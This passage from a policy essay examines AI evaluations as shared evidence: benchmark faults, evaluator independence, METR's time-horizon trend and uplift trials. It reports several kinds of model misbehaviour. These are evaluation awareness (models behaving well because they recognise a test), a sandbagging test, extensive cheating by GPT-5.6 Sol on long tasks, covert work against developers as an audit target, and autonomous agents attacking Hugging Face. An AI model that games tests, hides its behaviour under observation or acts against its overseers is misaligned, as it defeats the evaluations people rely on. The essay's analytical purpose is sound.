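These faults can favour either side. A check that rejects correct answers makes models look weaker than they are, while a problem that leaked into the training data makes them look stronger. Someone who saw scores level off on SWE-bench Verified might have concluded that AI was reaching its limits, but faults in the test caused some of the remaining failures. A coalition that wants to dismiss an unwelcome score can now cite these audits, and sometimes it will be right. But the audits also show that evaluators can find and correct such faults, and that a company and a test's own creator were willing to publish the results. Rivals could also inspect a sample of the tasks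 together before anyone sees a score, so that neither side can choose its objections to suit the result.

### Models that recognise a test

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness and usually detect it in the reasoning a model writes before it acts.

In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, worked with OpenAI to train models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from a user. In tests of OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% after the training. But the models' reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and experiments showed that recognising a test reduced covert behaviour. The researchers could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

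Apollo later tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when a high score might lead its developers to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. OpenAI reports that the model still scored 100% on two versions of the test and 99.6% on another. But Apollo found moderate or stronger signs of evaluation awareness in 52% of the samples and in none of the comparison cases. The high scores are reassuring, but less so if the model answered correctly because it recognised the test.

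Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith assume that experiments work best on subjects that don't act strategically, and a model that adjusts its behaviour to a test seems not to meet that condition. How much this matters depends on what the test is for. A patient in a hearing test can pretend not to hear a tone, but can't reliably pretend to hear one that is too quiet. Similarly, a model that completes a 32-step attack has shown that it can, provided that the evaluators have ruled out shortcuts and leaked answers. A failure is harder to interpret because the model might have been able to do more. The problem is worst for tests of how a model tends to behave, since a model can behave well under observation without behaving well elsewhere.

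The assumption therefore holds for evidence that a model has a dangerous ability and is weaker for evidence that it is safe. This gives the catastrophic-risk coalition a sound reason to discount reassuring results, but its opponents could fairly object that tests which can only show danger are useless as shared evidence. Researchers can partly answer this objection by rerunning the same model under conditions that differ in a single detail, and by reading its reasoning for signs that it has recognised that it is being tested. Rivals could also agree beforehand which results would count as reassuring. None of these remedies is complete, because a model's written reasoning may not reveal everything that affects its behaviour.

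A model's developers can also act strategically, because they decide how to train it, which version to submit and how much of its reasoning outsiders can see. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo access to reasoning records since GPT-5, but they depend on the company for that access.

### Who runs the tests and who pays for them

People can lose trust in a sound test if they discover an undisclosed interest behind it. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a record score on FrontierMath. In January 2025, contributors and outside researchers learned that OpenAI had paid for the test and had access to most of its problems and solutions, which set off a public argument. Epoch AI, which developed the test, said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement earlier, and admitted that it should have pushed harder to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems. It also said that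 OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the material, and that Epoch AI was keeping some problems back as a check. None of this showed that OpenAI had cheated, but it gave skeptics a reasonable basis to doubt the score.

Government institutes don't depend on company fees. AISI, founded in 2023, has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems. In August 2024 its American counterpart signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that promised access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. These agreements are voluntary, as OpenAI notes in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), so an institute that antagonised a company might lose access to its models. A government also decides what is worth testing, so a campaigner against discriminatory algorithms can trust AISI's cyber research and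 still wish the money had been spent on auditing welfare software.

Private evaluators need money as well as access. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asks who will pay for their work and says that the field needs a viable business model. Critics will suspect evaluators of being lenient if AI companies fund them, and the acceleration coalition may suspect them of being too strict if the money comes from charities that worry about catastrophic risk.

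### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, two of the largest developers promised outside evaluators much closer access. Autonomous AI systems at OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the details had alarmed the field. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month, several large developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included a commitment to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

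Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work, which Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this relationship with an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for access and funding are not settled, and it is discussing trials with non-profit organisations that would use their own money.

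OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo is examining whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR is studying the behaviour and monitoring of models in OpenAI's largest training run of a particular kind. Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire is analysing models during training. Depending on the task, assessors can see unreleased versions of models, source code and training data.

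That is far more than most outsiders have seen, but critics say it is less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have narrow remits, that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and praises the choice of organisations, but concludes that it does not fulfil Altman's pledge.

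Access to employees had become a sensitive subject a month earlier, when OpenAI fired three of them. Two believed the company had fired them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI told CNBC that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whichever account is right, the firings could discourage other employees from speaking freely, and evaluators may not learn what they are missing if employees are afraid to mention it.

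METR's work at Anthropic shows the benefits and limits of close access. The work began before the September pledges and is separate from them. METR's staff spent eleven weeks with internal data and interviewed employees to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They estimated, with wide uncertainty, that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to the technology blog Bot Mutiny, in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

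METR could publish its main conclusions, including one that Anthropic might not have welcomed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold set by the company. However, METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, he argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers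 go faster, which would increase the danger.

His reason is serious, but it leaves readers to rely on METR's judgement, which is easy for people who already trust METR. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the assessment led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. He also says that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations shaped the finding. A sceptic who regards METR as part of the catastrophic-risk coalition has little besides METR's judgement to rely on, and can't inspect the evidence that changed the team's minds.

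Joint fact-finding would let such sceptics help choose the evaluators and the questions. OpenAI and Anthropic made those choices largely by themselves or with evaluators they had selected. A company could let a critic from another coalition nominate one member of the team that sees its confidential information, without making that information public.

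## Measurements of the trend in AI capability

The coalitions also disagree about how fast AI is improving, and testing a single model cannot measure that. The best-known measurement is METR's chart of time horizons. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that AI researchers and Wall Street investors study the chart obsessively, and that AI companies compete for the highest score. METR publishes its data and analysis code, so critics can redo the calculations, and most of the argument is about what the trend means.

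### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours.

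According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, and times them on each task. It takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow person. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because the professionals lack the background knowledge of someone who does similar work every day.

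METR then runs the model six times on each task. Software scores the results, and reviewers look for cheating. METR plots the model's success against the length of the tasks and fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from near-certain success on the shortest tasks towards zero on the longest. A simple way to write the curve is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which p is one half), and b sets how steeply the curve falls.

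METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is much shorter because the curve falls slowly. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the internet forum LessWrong, noted that METR's original estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points imply that b is about 0.8. The formula then predicts that GPT-5 would complete 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks. It would put the 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR does not publish a 99% figure because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

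The curve falls slowly partly because a task's length is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a model. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

To find the trend, METR plots the horizons of the best models against their release dates and calculates how long the horizon takes to double. Kwa and colleagues found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth may have been faster since 2024.

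### The series and its corrections

In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and estimated 14 models' horizons again. These are some of the results:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (minutes) | Confidence interval (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
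| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

The doubling time was 196.5 days for the whole period since 2019, 130.8 days since 2023 and 88.6 days since 2024.

The new tasks changed some estimates greatly, raising GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowering that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, mainly because METR had changed the tasks. METR acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for selecting them. The new doubling time was within the old margin of error, but a rival who wanted a different answer could reasonably ask who chose the tasks and why.

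In March METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that stops a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older models. So the growth rates in the January table are probably slightly too high.

A bigger difficulty is that METR is running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she did not take the figure literally. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

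An independent check suggests that the trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, even if only one or two people finished it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in these times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Counting people's failed attempts, however, raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The trend could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because it would then have underestimated how long those tasks take. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

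METR's newest results appeared on 20 November 2026. According to the title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), those capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the new AI evaluations the models designed useful.

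### One set of figures and two forecasts

Suppose two forecasters accept the January table and agree that the best model of February 2026 had a horizon of 12 hours. One expects the growth since 2024 to continue, with a doubling every 88.6 days. That is 4.1 doublings in a year, so the horizon would reach about 209 hours, or more than five working weeks, by February 2027. The other thinks the recent growth is temporary and uses the doubling time since 2019, 196.5 days, which gives about 43 hours, or roughly one working week. Both rates predate the March correction. The starting point is also uncertain. If the forecasters used the ends of the interval for Opus 4.6 instead of 12 hours, their forecasts would range from 19 hours to about 1,150.

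The forecasters disagree about why growth sped up, and the table doesn't show the cause. One possible cause is reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for succeeding. It works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. The faster rate might last if developers can keep expanding this kind of training, but it might not if they have already made the easiest gains. METR's old tasks could not settle the disagreement even in February 2027, because both forecasts are far above the tasks' 16-hour limit. The longer tasks in the November update are therefore important to both sides.

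Each doubling may also not represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming a fixed relationship between how long a task takes humans and how hard it is for AI. He found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through this range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the chart probably exaggerates progress in that period. The correction matters less for growth since early 2025, when horizons were already longer than 30 minutes.

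### When the score depends on how evaluators treat cheating

In June 2026 METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated on so many of the informative long tasks that the result depended mainly on how METR scored the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
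| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares this to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 when you put on boots, which would make you question the scale.

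A company that wants to hand work to a model should count cheating as failure, because the work has not been done. Someone who wants to know how skilled the model is might exclude attempts that involved cheating, since a model that cheats may also be able to do the task honestly. But excluding them left METR with no data for several of its longest tasks. Counting cheating as success records everything the model achieved under the rules of the test, including things that would be worthless outside it.

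Rival coalitions could use the same runs of the same model to argue that progress had stalled, by citing 11.3 hours (slightly below the estimate for Opus 4.6), or that it had accelerated sharply, by citing 270 hours. They could agree in advance to count cheating as failure, but then a model's score could fall because it had become more inclined to cheat, even if its skill had increased. Tasks that are harder to cheat on would be a better solution.

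### Combining many tests into one index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. It estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is at the same time, using a method similar to the statistics for comparing pupils who have taken different exams. This lets Epoch AI add harder benchmarks as models approach top scores on the old ones. The disadvantage is that a point on the index, unlike an hour of human work, has no obvious meaning.

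People therefore try to convert one measure into the other. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The Russian technology site iXBT reports, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), that Epoch AI has measured growth of 14 points a year since late 2024. By Naam's rule, the horizon would double about every 130 days, almost exactly METR's rate since 2023. However, the rule comes from the models in METR's own sample, so the match only weakly confirms METR's trend. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has used a similar index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, which is well beyond the range in which anyone has shown that the conversion works.

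Combining benchmarks also does not make them representative. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, but these concentrate on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It did not find the same acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test in which models had no outside tools, though it had too little earlier data to be confident. Epoch AI cautions that progress may have accelerated less on tasks that are harder to check.

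A more basic objection to any claim about pace is that it depends partly on the scale chosen. An extra degree Celsius is the same amount of heat anywhere on the thermometer, but *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. If so, one scale could show that progress has doubled while another shows that it has merely continued. The index can still rank models, and a rival who prefers another scale can be asked which one and why.

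### What the companies report about AI research

The argument about pace matters most when it concerns AI research itself. If AI models speed up the work of building better models, the better models could speed it up further, a process called recursive self-improvement. AI companies hold the most relevant evidence, and outsiders can check little of it.

*Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The estimate is based largely on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After allowing for other uncertainties, METR widened the range to between 1.3 and 3. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the improvement, and that progress from 2023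 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

Others have drawn different lines through the same points. Mowshowitz accepts that the publicly released models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic developed Mythos, with no lasting change in pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph several ways and preferred a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. Even this lower figure is a substantial acceleration. But a jump caused by one larger model would be a poor reason to expect continuing acceleration.

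The cause of the acceleration is harder still to establish. METR attributed about 80% of it to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but, in METR's view, could not explain why it lasted. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration. Readers can't properly compare the two explanations because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure.

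METR's independence is also disputed. Its office is in the same building as several AI safety groups, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that one co-author declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. METR says it would now require someone in that situation to withdraw. The article also quotes a sceptic who complained that the report "is missing too much". Cotra disagrees with the sceptic about the danger but agreed that the debate most urgently needs more and better evidence, which both want from the companies.

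According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the share of research tasks that its AI agents completed on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring model training, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI's staff still credited people with most of the main ideas behind its latest models.

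These percentages don't come from a controlled test. iXBT notes that researchers may give agents different tasks as the agents improve. The success rate will rise more slowly than ability if researchers assign harder tasks, and faster if they learn which tasks suit an agent. Outsiders also can't inspect the tasks or decide for themselves what counts as success.

OpenAI found growth of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the Epoch index, 17% above the 14 points that Epoch AI had measured. Mother Jones contrasts this modest increase with METR's finding at Anthropic. The comparison is not exact, because METR compared Anthropic with its own past, while the OpenAI figure is compared with the best models from all companies. Anthropic may have been catching up, as Naam suggests. It would be much easier to tell whether the difference is real if the same outsiders applied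 a common method to both companies.

### How rivals read the same charts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group in the catastrophic-risk coalition, accepts the data and extrapolates from them. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes the group calling METR's measure the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. The group's scenario *AI 2027* assumed that horizons would grow ever faster as AI took over more AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director, said after METR's Anthropic report that an intelligence explosion seemed likely in 2027 after all. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the group's new forecast moved in the right direction but too far, and puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at under 50%. Kokotajlo and Mowshowitz both fear catastrophe and have read the same report, so their disagreement is over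 how far to extend the trend.

Witkin argues that METR timed too few people, that they were a biased sample, and that the tasks are contrived. METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from real work in several ways. For example, they involve no cooperation with others, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found that errors in the human times had little effect on the growth rate. This partly answers the complaint about timing but not the one about realism, since a trend on unrealistic tasks can also be steady.

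Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI progress, mostly accepts the data. When METR's chart appeared in 2025, he praised the care that went into its tasks in *The latest AI scaling graph*. He objected to measuring difficulty by how long a person takes, and to predictions that AI would soon manage most messy intellectual work that takes an hour. His first objection has some force, because a task can be slow for people and easy for a machine. In Fithian's results, human time hardly predicts difficulty for AI on tasks between 2 and 30 minutes, but predicts it fairly well on longer tasks. Marcus's second objection concerns extrapolation from programming to other kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined this using tests of driving, computer use and other skills. It found similar exponential growth but very different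 horizons, so a long horizon in programming does not imply a long one elsewhere.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, accepts that the charts may accurately describe performance on benchmarks, but he disputes that this performance carries over to real work. From data published by OpenAI and Google, he calculates that their AI agents complete 80% of real research tasks only when the tasks would take a person no more than about 16 minutes for OpenAI's agents and 9 minutes for Google's. The time horizons converted from index scores are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-world horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

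Naam's evidence is a serious challenge to treating METR's hours as hours of ordinary work, which METR itself warned against in January 2026. But the size of the gap is uncertain, partly because the longer horizons in his comparison are estimates from the five-point rule. Naam also notes that a specialist may be up to ten times faster than the people METR timed, and a tenfold difference would reduce the gap to a factor of about three or four. He adjusted OpenAI's figures for vague tasks and faulty tools, but changes in what researchers ask agents to do could still affect the growth rate. Outside evaluators could test his argument by timing one company's specialists on a random sample of its real tasks and running several generations of models on the same tasks.

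Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who view AI as a normal technology, disagree with the AI Futures Project mainly about how task performance leads to effects in the world. Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative tasks in November, and told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended ones. The commentator Richard Hanania, who also considers AI a normal technology, goes further in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*. He says that people who share this view prefer market indicators to statements from people in the industry, and cites Naam as a reason to be wary of capability charts.

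Market indicators also have a weakness, because a company could use AI to speed up its research for months before the results affected sales or employment elsewhere. The AI Futures Project is most worried about that period. Holders of the normal-technology view could reply that research has bottlenecks too, such as the time needed to run large experiments. METR examined such bottlenecks at Anthropic and saw no evidence that they would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about them several times and had little confidence in the conclusion. Anthropic removed that analysis from the published report.

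## Trials of how much AI helps people

A model that scores well on a test may be little help to someone who doesn't know what to ask, can't recognise a wrong answer or lacks the skill to follow the advice. Uplift studies measure that help directly by comparing what people achieve with and without AI.

The most rigorous uplift studies are randomised trials, which randomly assign who can use AI. With enough participants, the two groups will be similar in talent and experience, so AI is the most likely explanation for a large difference in their results. Researchers can register the main outcome before they start, which stops them from choosing a more convenient one later. They can also keep graders from knowing who had access to AI. Medicine has used these methods for decades and no AI policy coalition invented them, so rivals may trust them more than a benchmark that one side designed. But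 someone still has to choose the participants, tasks and models.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

By early 2025, AI models could beat biologists on written tests. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Experts disagreed about whether a beginner could use such answers to do laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a trial to test this, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

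The trial's 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a laboratory on five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. None of the tasks involved a dangerous virus. Researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

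The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. Across all participants, neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant. However, the AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The gap was widest in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

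Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues added an unplanned analysis that combined the results of all the tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model's assumptions are right, the true figure has a 95% chance of being in that range. Under the same model, the probability that AI helped at all was 85.5%.

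Participants' opinions suggest why the benefit was modest. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. The AI group lost confidence in AI during the trial, while the group without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. The models often made mistakes with DNA sequences, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model.

### What each side can claim from one interval

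Suppose that 20% of novices can do a laboratory task with the internet alone. AI would lower that share to about 15% at the bottom of the interval, but raise it to 28% at the central estimate and 52% at the top.

The interval includes both no effect (a ratio of 1) and a doubling of the success rate, so people who fear large uplift and people who doubt that AI helps can both cite it accurately. Those who fear uplift can add that many participants used the models poorly and that an attacker might have more than eight weeks to learn. Those who doubt it can add that slightly fewer people in the AI group achieved the main outcome. The trial gives little support to a claim that mid-2025 models made the average novice five times as successful, but it does not show that the models were useless.

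A larger trial might have separated these positions. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. With about 75 people per group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. But only 6.6% of the internet group finished. At that rate, by the same kind of calculation, a trial would need about 350 people per group to detect a doubling and about 1,800 to detect a 1.4-fold increase.

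A trial with an easier task would need fewer people. If half the internet group could complete the task, about 100 people per group would be enough to detect a 1.4-fold increase. But the success rate can't exceed 100%, so the trial could never show more than a doubling. Researchers would also learn less about whether AI helps beginners do something that most of them can't do otherwise.

### How people read the biology result

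Rivals would also have to decide beforehand how much each possible result should change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to do something similar. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Virologists, who knew the most about the work, overestimated both shares the most.

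The forecasters also estimated the risk that people would cause an enormous disease outbreak in 2028, either deliberately or by accident. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates also became less spread out, but this could be because of the trial's results or because the forecasters had seen each other's predictions.

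They then considered an imaginary repeat in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and their median estimate of the risk rose to 0.7%. Most of them therefore seem to have accepted that such a trial is relevant to the danger, which is a step towards agreeing on theory. But Parry and colleagues grouped people by expertise, so their study can't show whether rival coalitions would agree.

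Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, shares the catastrophic-risk coalition's concern about rare but very harmful misuse. In his post for METR, he concludes that the risk in 2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from written tests, a result that people with his concerns might have been tempted to dismiss. He also warns that the trial may underestimate what people could do once they learn to use the models well. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* emphasises the positive trend but acknowledges that it was not statistically significant. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, considers the trial one of the two most rigorous attempts so far to assess this risk empirically.

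The acceleration coalition could cite the same result to argue that fear of AI-assisted bioweapons went beyond the evidence. Someone with the normal-technology view could treat the gap between written tests and laboratory work as a typical case of ability that does not translate into practical effects.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as those with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy on a computer does not measure success in a laboratory, but the contrast with the laboratory result suggests that AI helps beginners much more with knowledge than with manual skill. Rivals who accept both results can still disagree about whether lack of knowledge or lack of manual skill is the greater obstacle for an attacker.

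The trial's funding may also help it gain acceptance. An association of AI companies and Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, each paid for part of it. Each had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. A critic of the industry might still object that employees of several AI companies helped design the study.

### Developers who thought they were working faster

A trial of software developers found that people can be wrong about whether AI is helping them. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR's Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 experienced developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. After a developer described a task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI for it. Each developer therefore worked both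 with and without AI, which reduced the effect of differences in skill.

The developers expected AI to shorten the jobs by 24%, while economists predicted 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. Jobs took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Afterwards, the developers still believed that it had saved them 20% of their time. This is a good reason to be wary of employees' estimates of their own speed, including those METR later collected at Anthropic.

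The developers in Becker and colleagues' trial knew their projects unusually well, the projects had high standards, and only 44% of the developers had previously used Cursor, the main AI tool in the trial. The researchers examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. They did not conclude that AI is useless to programmers, and they warned that later models might speed up the same people doing the same work.

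METR began a second trial in August 2025 to find out. METR (2026) reports these changes in the time a job took when developers could use AI:

| Developers | Change in time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16 people) | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers (10 people) | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers (47 people) | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

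METR considers the new estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Developers who ran several AI agents at once had difficulty saying how long each task took.

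METR thinks the missing jobs are those where AI helps most, so the true benefit is probably larger than the table suggests. This is plausible, but it assumes developers can tell when AI will help them, and those in the first trial could not. A sceptic could therefore accept every figure in the table and still doubt that the missing jobs would have raised the estimate.

People have used the two trials for opposite purposes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the 19% slowdown with the large gains that industry leaders promise. After the second trial, some posts claimed that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected that METR itself considered the data too compromised to support this. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, wrongly describes the estimate for the original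 developers as essentially unchanged, although it had gone from a slowdown to a speed-up. METR may have contributed to this mistake by calling the new result a "speedup of -18%".

### More code, but not as many finished products

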